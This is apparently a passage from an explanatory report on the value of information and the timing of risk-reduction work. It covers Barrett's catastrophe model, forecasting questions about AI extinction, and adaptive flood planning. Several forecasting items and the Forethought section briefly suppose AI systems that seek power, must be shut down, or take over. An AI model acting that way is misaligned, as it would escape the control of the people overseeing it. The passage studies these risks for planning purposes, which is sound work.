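If the project on B removed only 0.1 points, even perfect knowledge about A would be worth nothing, because the project on A would be better in both worlds. The foundation would be just as unsure about A as before, but learning the answer would not change its spending. Planners who study whatever they are most uncertain about can waste money this way.

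In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never has a negative expected value for someone who has exact probabilities, updates them by Bayes' rule and maximises expected value. Bradley and Steele explain the idea behind the proof in *Can free evidence be bad?* (2016). Someone who learns the evidence first can choose the best option for each possible finding, so their expected value is the average of those best results. This is at least as high as the best average they could get by choosing one option without the evidence. In the foundation's table, the expected value is 1.3 with the evidence and 1.0 without it. *The value of cost-free uncertain evidence* (2021) extends the theorem to some cases where the evidence is itself uncertain.

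A particular finding can still be disappointing. After good news about A, the foundation expects to remove only 0.8 points, down from 1.0. The theorem also assumes that learning does not change the outcomes. Bradley and Steele give the example of a friend who offers to reveal the end of a novel, which would spoil the book.

### Barrett's method for catastrophes

Most calculations of this kind express every outcome in money or some other common unit. Analysts who study threats to life then need to price a life, and often use the value of a statistical life, which economists usually derive from what people pay to avoid small risks of dying. Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, argues that such prices may be inappropriate for global catastrophic risk (GCR) because of its scale. Published estimates of the value of preventing a global catastrophe range from $10 billion to infinity. A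 catastrophe's indirect effects are also hard to price, because they depend on how people would behave and how much damage civilisation could take before collapsing.

Barrett instead measures how much each option reduces the annual probability of a global catastrophe per dollar. Expressing the benefit in money or lives would require multiplying each result by the loss from a catastrophe. If that loss is the same for every option, it does not affect which one is best, so the planner can leave it out. Baum and Barrett (2018) caution in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk* that catastrophes differ in severity and that it is debatable whether an infinite loss cancels out.

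Barrett then asks how much a funder could pay for research before the research stopped improving overall cost-effectiveness. At that point,

risk reduction before ÷ cost before = risk reduction after ÷ (cost after + value of research),

where "before" refers to the option the funder would choose without the research and "after" to the option it would choose with it. Rearranging gives

value of research = cost before × (risk reduction after ÷ risk reduction before) − cost after.

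For perfect information about danger A, this is 30 × (1.3 ÷ 1.0) − 30, or 9 units, the same as before.

### Asteroids, comets and nuclear war

Barrett illustrates the method with three dangers. Telescopes can see bright asteroids and comets more than a kilometre wide long before they could hit the Earth. He assumes that one strikes about every 300,000 years and that 15% of them are still undiscovered. The known ones pose no significant threat for the next century, so the remaining risk comes from the undiscovered ones and is about 1 in 2 million per year. Dark comets called Damocloids are much harder to see, and their impact rate could be anything from zero to four times that of the whole bright population. For nuclear war, he assumes an annual probability of at most 0.1%, and most likely 0.01%.

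A funder can choose between two measures. A 30-year programme to track and deflect asteroids would cost $7.5 billion, but it would not help against dark comets or nuclear war. A year's supply of food for 7 billion people would cost $1.8 trillion, or about 70 cents per person per day, and could help people survive the loss of harvests after an asteroid impact, a comet impact or a nuclear war. Barrett assumes that each measure removes between 10% and 90% of the risk from each danger it addresses. He ran the model 10,000 times, varying the uncertain quantities.

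| Dangers included | Average cut in annual risk per $1 billion: tracking and deflection | Average cut in annual risk per $1 billion: food | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids, comets and nuclear war | 1 in 25 million | 1 in 10 million | $2 billion |
| Asteroids and comets only | 1 in 25 million | 1 in 500 million | $400 million |

Food looks better than tracking when the model includes nuclear war, because nuclear war is far more likely than an impact and only the food would help after a nuclear war. Without nuclear war in the model, tracking looks much better. A space agency that considered only impacts would therefore choose tracking, while a government that considered all three dangers would choose food. Barrett concludes that planners should assess catastrophes together. He also recommends starting with rough estimates for many dangers and remedies, then using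 the value of information to decide which estimates to improve first.

Food was more cost-effective than tracking in 80% of the runs that included nuclear war, so research had a fair chance of changing the choice. Without nuclear war, tracking was better in 99.9% of runs, so research would change the choice only about once in a thousand times. The research was still worth $400 million, probably because the funder would spend $1.8 trillion on food in those rare cases, and even a modest improvement in cost-effectiveness would then be worth a great deal. A funder with a smaller budget would gain much less.

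Barrett's model has no budget limit and leaves out the cost of the research. It assumes that every global catastrophe is equally bad, that the probabilities stay constant, and that none of the three dangers makes another more likely. The model leaves out some advantages of the food, which people could also use in a pandemic or eat when it was time to replace it. Barrett calls the model "notional" and did not include the latest asteroid surveys. Perfect information is an upper limit that real research would not reach.

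One step in Barrett's mathematics is also questionable. He derives his formula from averages, but his simulation applies it to each run separately and then averages the results. The two methods can give different answers because the average of a ratio usually differs from the ratio of the averages. Applying the formula separately to the foundation's two worlds gives zero if A is hard and 30 × (0.8 ÷ 0.2) − 30 = 90 units if A is easy. The average is 45 units, five times the correct answer of 9. Barrett defends the step by assuming that costs and probabilities are uncorrelated, but that assumption does not remove the discrepancy. The ranking of the two measures does not depend on this step, so it is more reliable than the dollar values.

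### Ranking questions about AI risk

Planners need to identify a question before they can estimate how much its answer is worth. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way of finding good questions in *Conditional Trees*, a report for the Forecasting Research Institute. A conditional tree is a diagram that links possible events to a later outcome and shows how much each event would change the outcome's probability. The outcome in this study was human extinction caused by AI by 2100, with extinction defined as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000.

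The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events. They asked each person to name events that were at least 10% likely and would greatly change their estimate of the risk, then turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question. The researchers used those judgments, along with rankings by colleagues standing in for experts worried about AI, to choose a shorter list. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question, and 11 experts worried about AI answered some of them too. On average, these experts put the risk of extinction at 17%, and the superforecasters put it at 0.25%.

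The researchers scored each question by how much of a person's uncertainty about extinction the answer would be expected to remove:

score = [H(p) − q × H(p₁) − (1 − q) × H(p₀)] ÷ H(p).

Here p is the probability the person currently assigns to extinction, and q is the probability they assign to the event. They would revise p to p₁ if the event happened and to p₀ if it did not. H is entropy, −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), which measures uncertainty and is zero when the outcome is certain. An event scores well if it is reasonably likely and would change the forecast a lot.

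A score of a few per cent is better than it sounds. The foundation's study of danger A would score about 4% as a guide to whether A will strike. Even knowing for certain whether A is hard would score only about 12%, because the foundation still would not know whether A will strike.

| Event | Superforecasters' average score | Experts' average score |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the world's response does little to prevent a repeat | 6.3% | Not asked |
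| By 2030, AI systems stop many people from voting, travelling or using their money | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| By 2050, developers have to shut down an expensive AI system that seeks power | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| By 2030, specialists think people will be able to make an extinction-level pathogen fairly cheaply | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| By 2070, no AI system is both highly capable and apparently aligned, meaning that it reliably does what people intend | 0.4% | 14.7% |

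The researchers also asked the superforecasters to rate popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold, two public forecasting websites. Among questions due to be settled by 2030, those from the interviews scored nine times as high on average as those from the websites (p = 0.025). Among later questions, they scored eleven times as high, but that difference could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.10). The highest-scoring website question, at 0.28%, asked whether OpenAI would announce by mid-2027 that it had solved the main technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI. The comparison makes the new method look somewhat better than it is, because people choose questions on these websites for being interesting in themselves and rarely as clues to something else.

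The two groups also valued different evidence. Superforecasters gave their highest scores to questions about concrete harm, while the experts learned more from questions about alignment. On average, the superforecasters would become slightly less worried if there were no aligned AI by 2070, perhaps because they would take that as a sign that nobody had built very advanced AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a related project with 22 participants, in which people who were less worried about AI also put more weight on concrete harms.

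The evidence for the method is promising but thin. The question about AI systems that stop people from voting or using their money scored high largely because of one superforecaster, who thought the event 0.5% likely but would have raised their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. None of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant. Many forecasters struggled at first to give conditional probabilities that were consistent with one another. McCaslin and colleagues also know of little evidence that forecasts over such long periods are accurate. The method is laborious, and the experts were more willing to be interviewed than to rate questions. The public can now forecast on ten questions in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), which runs until 2100.

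A high score also does not mean that a planner should pay for the answer, because the score does not depend on any decision. When the project on B removes only 0.1 points, the foundation's study still scores 4% but is worth nothing. Planners would have to go through the list and ask which answers would change a grant, and which they could get by paying for research. Research could help settle whether dangerous pathogens will be cheap to make, but for most of the other questions planners can only wait and see.

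### Findings that nobody acts on

The foundation's study has no value if the board would refuse to move money from A to B after good news, perhaps because the staff have spent years on that danger. If there is a 50% chance that the board would follow the evidence, the study's value falls from 0.14 points to 0.07, or about 2 units. A funder can check this before buying a study by asking its board what it would do after each possible result.

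Barrett sees a similar difficulty on a larger scale. His method assumes that one funder pays for everything or that funders coordinate, and that the goal is the largest reduction in risk per dollar. In reality, many organisations and people make these decisions, each with a limited budget and other goals. NASA, for example, works on particular hazards such as asteroids, while a retailer such as Walmart makes choices that affect how well society could cope with a disaster. Barrett still expects clear findings to have some influence. Governments could move money from weak programmes to stronger ones, and researchers could choose more useful topics.

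Research can also be worth more in total than it is to any one decision-maker, because many can use the same results. Suppose ten foundations each must choose between similar projects on A and B, and their projects do not reduce one another's benefits. The study is worth about 4.2 units to each foundation, so none would pay 10 units for it alone, but together they should be willing to pay up to 42.

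### Research that creates hazards

Some research can cause the disaster it is meant to help prevent. A laboratory might make a virus more contagious to learn whether it could start a pandemic, and the virus might escape. The foundation can subtract this danger from the value of the information. If a study of A had a 0.2% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, it would add 0.2 points of risk for an expected benefit of only 0.14, so the foundation should refuse it even if it were free. A perfect study with the same danger would still be worth buying for less than 3 units.

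Research that is safe to carry out can still produce dangerous findings. A detailed answer to the question about cheap extinction-level pathogens could help someone who wanted to make one. A funder should consider who else will read the results and whether a less detailed answer would be enough for its decision. If it only needs to know whether to move money from A to B, it may not need to know exactly how an attack would work.

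Sometimes a safer study can answer the same question as a dangerous experiment. Baum and Barrett describe how, before the first nuclear test, some Manhattan Project physicists suspected that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. They studied the problem using known physics and found this was very unlikely. The calculations could not ignite the atmosphere, whereas the test would have if the fear had been correct.

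### When information looks harmful

Good's theorem requires exact probabilities. A planner who uses a range of probabilities may be willing to pay to avoid learning something, as Bradley and Steele show with an example. Two urns hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how they are divided between the urns. Someone tosses a fair coin to choose an urn and draws a marble from it. A bet on this draw pays 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white.

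Before learning which urn it is, a person should put the chance of black at exactly 50%, because any surplus of black marbles in one urn means an equal shortage in the other. The bet's expected value is then 1. Once they know which urn it is, the chance of black could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the expected value could be anything from −1 to 3. Philosophers call this widening "dilation". Someone who follows MaxMinEU judges each option by its lowest expected value, so they will now refuse the bet and get nothing. They can foresee this, so they should be willing to pay any amount below 1 to avoid finding out which urn it is.

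The foundation could face the same problem. Suppose danger A comes from one of two equally likely sources, and a project would work against only one of them, but the foundation has no idea which one the project would work against. The project would remove 2 points if it worked, so it is worth 1.0 point on average, more than the 0.8 points from the project on B. But if a study identified the source of the danger, the foundation could say only that the project would remove between 0 and 2 points. Under MaxMinEU, it would then switch to B, whichever source the study identified. It would therefore lose 0.2 points because of the study, and at A's usual rate it should pay up to 6 units to avoid the study.

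Bradley and Steele explain the urn result by imagining a committee. Mrs Black thinks all the black marbles are in the first urn, and Mr White thinks they are all in the second. Each would welcome the information if they could decide alone what to do with it. But both know the committee will disagree about the bet and turn it down, so both prefer not to learn.

Bradley and Steele think it is irrational to pay to avoid free evidence, but they do not want to give up imprecise credences. They therefore favour a more permissive rule, which rejects an option only if another is better on every probability in the range. They prove that this rule never requires anyone to pay to avoid evidence, though it sometimes allows it. The rule improves on MaxMinEU but gives the foundation little guidance, because after the study it would allow the foundation to fund either project.

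Bradley and Steele assume that people cannot control their later choices. A foundation that prefers MaxMinEU can still commit itself in advance by signing the grant for the project on A before the study's result comes out. It would then have no reason to pay anyone to withhold the result from it.

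## Deciding whether to act now or wait to learn more

The example foundation could buy its study and read the result before making a grant. But evidence about long-term dangers often takes years to arrive, and in that time the catastrophe may happen or a remedy may stop working. The foundation then has to compare what it would gain by learning more with what it would lose by waiting.

### The value of keeping options open

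Suppose, using invented figures, that a programme to protect against danger A costs 8 units and would avert a loss the foundation values at 100. The chance of the loss is 18% if A is hard and 2% if A is easy, and A is equally likely to be either. The foundation cannot get its money back once it pays, but if it waits, it will learn for certain whether A is hard.

| | A is hard | A is easy | Average |
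|---|---|---|---|
| Protect now | 10 | −6 | 2 |
| Wait, then protect only if A is hard | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| The same, if delay destroys a third of the protection | 4 | 0 | 2 |

A planner using ordinary cost-benefit analysis would recommend protecting now, because the average loss averted is 10 units and the cost is 8. Waiting is worth 3 units more than protecting now, because the foundation avoids wasting its money if A is easy. Economists call this difference the quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

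If delay destroys a share d of the protection, waiting is worth 5 − 9d, which equals 2 when d is one-third. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives the general rule that a project should go ahead only when the cost of deferring it exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting. Waiting is less attractive when the information is poorer. If the evidence were right only 80% of the time, waiting would be worth 3.4 units if delay destroyed none of the protection, and the foundation should act at once if delay would destroy more than about 19% of it.

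The idea comes from two papers on conservation and public works. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area before anyone knows how much people will value it. Developers can build later, but nobody can restore the area once it is built on. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, discussed a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests, and called this reason for delay the "irreversibility effect".

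Arrow and Fisher assumed that information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. Hanemann (1985) calls this "independent learning" in *Quasi-Option Value*. But if the foundation could find out whether A is hard only by starting the programme, it would learn nothing by waiting.

A planner may also be able to spend a little now to keep an option open. Suppose delay would destroy half the protection, so that waiting is worth only 0.5 units. If the foundation could prevent that loss by spending 1 unit now on training staff, it could then wait for the evidence and expect to gain 4 units, which is better than either protecting now or waiting without the training.

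### When the prospect of learning justifies less precaution

It seems natural that someone who expects to learn more should always keep more options open. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, showed that this is not always so. Let x be today's choice, y a later choice that x may restrict, and p the list of probabilities the planner will hold when choosing y. The best the planner can then expect is

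J(x, p) = the highest value of Σ pᵢ U(x, y, zᵢ) over the choices of y that x allows,

where U is the planner's utility and the zᵢ are the possible states of the world. Epstein's condition concerns the slope of J with respect to x, meaning how much a little more x today would add. If this slope is a convex function of p (one that curves upwards), the prospect of better information never lowers the best x. If it is concave (curving downwards), the prospect never raises it. If it is neither, the direction depends on the particular information.

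At the best x, the slope averages zero over everything the planner might learn. Better information spreads the later probabilities further apart. If the slope is a convex function of those probabilities, this raises its average above zero, so a little more x becomes worthwhile.

In one of Epstein's examples, a planner decides how much farmland to leave intact and how much to turn into roads, which is irreversible. Leaving an extra field intact is valuable later if the planner still wants a field there. Otherwise the planner can pave it then, and having left it intact adds nothing. The later value of the extra field is therefore its expected advantage over a road or zero, whichever is larger. This value is convex in the planner's beliefs, so better information raises it on average, and a planner who expects better information should pave less today.

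Another example has the opposite result. A person divides their wealth among three periods. Savings from the first period earn a known return, savings from the second earn an uncertain one, and evidence about the uncertain return may arrive before the second saving decision. Money spent in the first period can't be recovered, so the prospect of evidence can be a reason to save more. But the evidence would also help the person use their savings well, so they could afford to save less. Which effect is larger depends on risk aversion, measured by the same kind of coefficient as Martin and Pindyck's η. The prospect of evidence increases saving if the coefficient is below 1, reduces it if above 1, and makes no difference at exactly 1.

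Suppose the coefficient is 2, savings from the first period keep their value, and savings from the second are equally likely to quadruple or to shrink to a quarter. Someone who weighs the three periods equally would save 71.1% of their wealth in the first period if they didn't expect to learn the return in advance, but 70.3% if they would learn it before deciding how much to save in the second. With these invented numbers, expecting to learn the return makes them slightly less cautious.

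Economists disagree about how often the irreversibility effect fails. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that it holds more widely than Epstein's examples suggest, partly because his condition is sufficient but not necessary. They regard two exceptions as special and probably unimportant in practice. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* also defends the effect, but accepts that it fails when people are unwilling to shift consumption between periods. In Epstein's savings model, that unwillingness corresponds to a high coefficient. Economists often use values between 2 and 5, so this exception may be more common than Narain and colleagues thought.

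### Climate policy

Both acting on climate change and waiting to act can have irreversible consequences. Carbon dioxide emitted today can warm the planet for centuries, which is a reason to cut emissions before anyone knows exactly how harmful the warming will be. But there is also a reason to wait, because a government that replaces its power stations cannot recover all the money if the warming turns out to be mild. The OECD therefore treats both benefits and policy costs as potentially irreversible.

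To see how the two interact, suppose the foundation could cancel its protection and recover part of the cost if A turned out to be easy.

| Share of cost recoverable | Value of protecting now | Loss of protection from delay above which acting now is better |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 33% |
| Half | 3 | 22% |
| All | 5 | 0% |

When a foundation can recover everything it commits, it has no reason to wait. Similarly, a government can repeal a carbon tax more easily than it can remove a dam, so it needs less certainty to introduce the tax than to build the dam.

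The case for waiting also depends on how soon the evidence will arrive. The IPCC's likely range for climate sensitivity barely changed for forty years, so a government that had put off cutting emissions until scientists narrowed the range would have kept emitting throughout. Evidence about the cost of clean energy came faster, but much of it came from building wind and solar plants, so governments could not have obtained that evidence by waiting.

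Rennels and colleagues found that cutting too little can lead to much more regret than cutting too much. This suggests that the irreversible harm deserves more weight than the irreversible cost, but the finding depends heavily on disputed models of economic growth.

### Adopting a risky technology while learning about it

Adopting a new technology may be the irreversible step. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) model an economy whose many sectors can adopt a technology such as generative AI while society learns about the risks of misuse. They find that the best course is to adopt gradually, starting slowly and then speeding up.

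*Regulating Transformative Technologies* finds that if the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, society should adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly. Faster improvement raises the benefits, but it also raises what society could lose by adopting the technology before understanding the danger. The published version also finds that firms adopt inefficiently when they do not bear all the damage they cause, and that a rule treating every sector alike would help but would not generally be enough.

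Gans (2024) points to a drawback of caution, citing evidence that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% when courts seemed likely to extend manufacturers' liability. Caution that discourages invention can deprive people of useful products for years, and a planner has to count that loss when deciding whether to wait.

The case for delay is weaker if people can discover a technology's harms only by using it. Suppose a technology has benefits worth 8 units and is equally likely to do 18 or 2 units of damage. Adopting it everywhere would lose 2 units on average. If evidence will arrive anyway, society should wait and adopt the technology only if the damage is low, which is worth 3 units on average. But if the evidence comes only from use, waiting is worth nothing. Society would do better to adopt the technology in a tenth of the economy, even if it could never reverse that step. On average,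 it would lose 0.2 units in that tenth and gain 2.7 from being able to adopt the technology elsewhere if the damage proved low, for a total of 2.5. These figures are invented, and the calculation works only if harm stays within that tenth of the economy, so a trial makes no sense for a technology that could cause a global catastrophe from a single site.

### Which work to do early

People who work to reduce existential risk also have to decide what to do first. Ord's 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* begins with a reason to wait, which he calls nearsightedness. People see distant dangers poorly, so someone who spends a decade on one now may later find that they chose the wrong danger or the wrong approach, or that others would have done the work anyway. Ord thought specific research could plausibly be worth less than a tenth as much if done early rather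 than later.

Other work is more valuable when done early, and Ord lists three kinds: setting the right course, improving one's skills or organisation, and increasing the labour available later. Setting a better course or learning a useful skill sooner leaves more time to benefit from it. An hour spent early on persuading others to join might produce a hundred hours of work later, though a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse. Ord thought it plausible that such work could be worth ten times as much if done early.

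Some research must also start early because each step depends on the one before. Ord was least sure how important this reason was. His general advice had an exception for early research that shows whether a danger is credible or gives a field enough academic standing to grow.

He advised concentrating on course setting, self-improvement and growth for the next decade, which has now passed, and doing more specialised research later. In 2014 he was relying on surveys whose median dates for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI were 2040 and 2050. By March 2026 his own median date for AI that transforms the world was 2038. His reasoning therefore supports specialised work on AI more strongly now than when he wrote the essay, though people may still be nearsighted about more distant dangers.

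### Giving now or investing to give later

Uncertainty about which work will matter later is less of a problem for money than for specialised labour, because a donor can spend money on whatever proves most important. Ord points out that investments returning a few per cent a year above inflation would buy about twice as much labour after two or three decades. A donor who waited would also know more by then.

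If a foundation waits to give, its money may come too late, and other funders may already have funded the best projects. Suppose its money doubles over 25 years, with a one in three chance that by then the danger will have struck or the fund will have lost its purpose. One unit invested is then worth 1.33 units on average, compared with one unit given now. If other funders' spending has halved the good that an additional unit does, the figure falls to 0.67, and the foundation should give now. If it also expects to choose projects twice as well after 25 years of learning, the figure returns to 1.33, and it should invest. These assumptions are invented, but each is reasonable, and changing one of them reverses the decision.

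Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* argues that funders should probably spend more now on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level general abilities. It estimates that funding associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources, grew by roughly 37% a year from 2015 to 2021. At that rate, spending on a problem would be 6.6 times as high after six years. If returns were logarithmic, an extra dollar would then do only about 15% as much good as at the start, and few investments would grow enough to make up for that.

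Growth in funding can also stop suddenly. The paper names the FTX Foundation as an important source of money for reducing AI risk, but the foundation's funding disappeared when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed in November 2022. A donor who had held back because others seemed ready to pay would have had to reconsider. Donors who control only part of a field's money also have to consider how other donors will respond. If one foundation saves and another funder spends more now to fill the gap, the saving mainly changes who pays first.

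### Why unlikely early arrivals may deserve extra effort

The timing of a danger is often uncertain, and the work that would help may depend on it. For example, *Timing of existential risk mitigation* points out that if climate change did great harm within the next decade, the cause would probably be unforeseen feedbacks rather than accumulated warming.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argues that scenarios in which a danger arrives early may deserve more effort than their probability alone would justify. People will have had little time to work on the danger in these scenarios, so an extra unit of work is likely to do more good. Preparing for an early arrival also falls entirely to people working now, since those who start later can help only with a late one.

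Cotton-Barratt compared AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving 20 to 70 years away. He assumed logarithmic returns because nobody knew how hard the safety problem was. The next unit of work is then worth an amount proportional to 1/r, where r is all the work that people will do on the problem before they need the answer. This gives

value of early work ÷ value of late work = (p_early ÷ p_late) × (n_early ÷ n_late) × (r_late ÷ r_early),

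where "early" and "late" refer to the scenario that the work is for, p is the scenario's probability, and n is how relevant work done today would be to it. Colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford estimated the three ratios, and their median estimates were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. The product is 3.3, so work aimed at early arrival was about three times as valuable, even though early arrival was less than a quarter as likely.

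This calculation treats future work as fixed. Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes that work attracts more work, so that raising the total done so far by 1% also raises all later totals by 1%. The third ratio then becomes past work on the late problem divided by past work on the early one, with a median estimate of 3. The result is 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, so in this model work on late arrival is about one and a half times as valuable as work on early arrival.

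He expected the truth to lie between the two models. The estimates behind them varied widely. In the first model, combining the lowest estimates of the three ratios gives 0.12, and combining the highest gives 153. His firmest conclusion was that neither kind of work was better by several orders of magnitude, so a very good project of either kind could be better than an ordinary project of the other.

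Cotton-Barratt also suspected that people avoid preparing for early arrivals because they fear looking foolish. Even if a 1% chance justifies the work, it will seem like a waste in hindsight 99 times out of 100.

### Arguments against favouring early arrival

Cotton-Barratt's formula leaves out how good the future would be if the work succeeded. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) adds this factor. It considers three dates by which AI might do all AI research and development without people, 2027, 2035 and 2045, and compares how much good the same effort would do in each case, leaving aside how likely each date is. The gain from work to stop AI from taking over is

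reduction in the chance of takeover × expected value of the future without a takeover.

Two researchers estimated the second factor by multiplying the chances of avoiding several other failures, such as a handful of people seizing power. On a scale where 1 is a near-best future, one researcher's estimates were 0.21 if AI arrived in 2027, 0.27 for 2035 and 0.14 for 2045. The other's were 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043. Both rated 2035 highest. They thought that a few people would be more likely to seize power if AI arrived very early, and that authoritarian governments would have more influence if it arrived late. On these figures, someone who could reduce the chance of takeover by 1 percentage point if AI arrived in 2035 should favour preparing for 2027 only if they could reduce it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points if AI arrived then.

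Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well meet that standard. Funders probably cannot, because new organisations take time to build and there would be few good uses for a sudden increase in money before 2027. If AI arrives later, resources also have more time to grow. At the 10% to 25% a year that Forethought reports for the effective altruism community, they would grow two- to sixfold in eight years. For work that improves the future if there is no takeover, Forethought tentatively favours scenarios in which AI arrives even later.

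The two researchers acknowledge that they might have ranked the dates differently on another day, so their figures are weak evidence. The formula is more persuasive. A planner who considers only where the danger is most neglected will overvalue any scenario in which humanity survives one danger but probably fails in some other way.

In his March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord objects to planning around any single date. His 80% interval for the arrival of transformative AI runs from 3 to 100 years away. He thinks governments and academics should do more to prepare for early arrival, but that specialists in AI risk may already be doing too much of this and neglecting projects that take five years or more to pay off. His example is writing a book, which takes about five years to have much effect. He sees a one in five chance that transformative AI will arrive first, so the book keeps 80%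 of the value it would otherwise have, a modest loss if it is several times better than the next best project. Ord adds that AI safety work done now may still have an advantage because the field is more neglected than it will be later.

Slow research may still be useful even if capable AI arrives early. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that people could give an unfinished research programme to capable AI systems and ask them to continue it. Without such a programme, people would have to rely more on the systems' judgement about what to study. The argument assumes that the systems are good enough to do the research and safe enough to trust with it, so it is weakest if AI becomes dangerous before it becomes useful for safety research.

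### Dangers that give no usable warning

All the calculations in favour of waiting assume that evidence will arrive in time. Ord thinks we probably won't know when AI will transform the world until the transformation is already happening, when only crude responses will be possible. He also criticises ministers who use the uncertainty as an excuse to believe whichever date they prefer. He compares them to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as though it won't.

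Suppose the foundation will learn whether danger A is hard, but has only a probability q of learning this in time to put the protection in place. If it learns too late, waiting achieves nothing. Waiting is therefore worth 5q units, while protecting now is still worth 2, so the foundation should wait only if q is above 40%.

A warning is useful only if it leaves enough time to prepare. Astronomers can find most large asteroids decades before an impact, so governments may be able to wait until astronomers find one on a collision course before building the means to deflect it. The warning for a dark comet would be too short to stockpile food, so people would need to have done so before anyone found one heading for the Earth.

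If a danger would come without warning, a lack of warning signs is not evidence that it is unlikely. A planner who treats a decade without such signs as good news may cut protection for no reason.

The foundation can also pay to make warnings more usable, either by detecting the danger sooner or by preparing protection it can deploy faster. Suppose a monitoring system would raise q from 30% to 60%. Without the system, the foundation's best choice is to protect now, which is worth 2 units. With the system, waiting is worth 3 units, so the foundation should pay up to 1 unit for it. If the system raised q only to 40%, it would be worth nothing, because waiting would still be no better than protecting now.

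## Writing the conditions for change into the plan

A foundation that waits for evidence has to recognise it when it comes. It can prepare by choosing signposts and triggers. A signpost is a quantity that planners watch, and a trigger is the value at which they change the plan.

Without a trigger, people may change course too late. Staff can find something wrong with each new report that danger A is easy, and the board may agree because no single report is decisive. People may also overreact to weak evidence. A trigger helps with both problems if the foundation sets it before anyone knows whose project the news will favour.

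Triggers can also help people who disagree about probabilities. Two engineers may disagree about how fast the sea will rise but still agree to build a higher wall once the water reaches a certain mark. However, planners can write triggers only for evidence they have thought of, so they also need regular reviews to deal with surprises.

### Adaptive pathways

*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) presents a method for building conditions for change into a plan under deep uncertainty. Planners start with their existing measures and ask how much change each can withstand, much as users of Robust Decision Making look for the conditions in which a strategy fails.

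Suppose danger B comes from laboratories that handle a dangerous pathogen, and the example foundation pays inspectors to check them. There are 20 such laboratories, and the inspectors can cover up to 60. Above 60, some laboratories would go unchecked and the inspections would no longer be adequate. Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel (2019), in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)*, call such a limit an adaptation tipping point. The figures here are invented.

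The limit is 60 laboratories in every scenario, but the date when the foundation will reach it is uncertain. It will take 20 years if two new laboratories open each year, 10 years if four open, and less than 7 if six open. The foundation can therefore start planning for the limit before anyone agrees on the rate of growth.

The planners next list the measures that could take over and find the limit of each. A larger team of inspectors might cope with 150 laboratories. Automatic monitoring equipment might cope with any number, but only if builders install it while constructing each laboratory. Planners usually draw the possible routes like a metro map, with time or the changing condition along one axis. Each measure is a line that ends at its tipping point, and the stations mark where planners can transfer to another measure.

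The map helps planners choose first steps that keep later routes open. For example, even if the foundation expects to hire more inspectors, it could pay builders to leave space for monitoring equipment in new laboratories. This would cost little now, and without the space the foundation might not be able to switch to automatic monitoring later.

Finally, the planners choose a preferred route, the signposts they will monitor, and the triggers for moving to the next measure. Each trigger has to come early enough for people to build that measure before the old one fails. The planners later redraw the map if they learn that a limit was wrong or that a new route has opened, perhaps because some equipment has become much cheaper.

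### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

London's flood defences show how such a plan works. The Thames Barrier is a row of movable gates across the river in east London. The Environment Agency, the public body in charge of flood defence in England, closes the gates against dangerous tides. The barrier opened in the early 1980s, and its designers intended it to give full protection until 2030. Together with 330 km of walls and embankments, it protects about 1.4 million people and £321 billion worth of homes. In 2002 the agency began work on a plan for the rest of the century, which the government approved in 2012.

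Reeder and Ranger, in *How do you adapt in an uncertain world?*, explain that the planners began with the defences instead of the climate projections. They worked out how much higher the water could get before each part of the system failed, and what could replace it. The highest limit was a rise of 5 metres. Above that, London would be difficult to protect in its current form, and people might have to leave some areas.

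The planners then compared these limits with scenarios for extreme water levels, which depend on both the average sea level and the height of storm surges. Their most likely figure was a rise of 90 cm by 2100. They also wanted a worst case, because the climate models of the time left out important processes such as the movement of ice sheets. They first put the worst case at 4.2 metres by adding the largest plausible increases from every known source, without asking whether these would all occur together. After new modelling and a closer look at evidence from the distant past, they lowered it to 2.7 metres.

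The planners mapped four main routes through the century. The table shows the route that keeps the present barrier.

| Approximate rise in water level | What the Environment Agency would do |
|---|---|
| 20–30 cm | Raise smaller defences around the estuary |
| 60–70 cm | Turn the barrier's gates further so that they hold back higher water, and restore high walls upstream |
| 80–90 cm | Improve the barrier itself and raise the defences downstream |
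| 2.3 m | Use a different route, because an improved barrier would no longer be enough |

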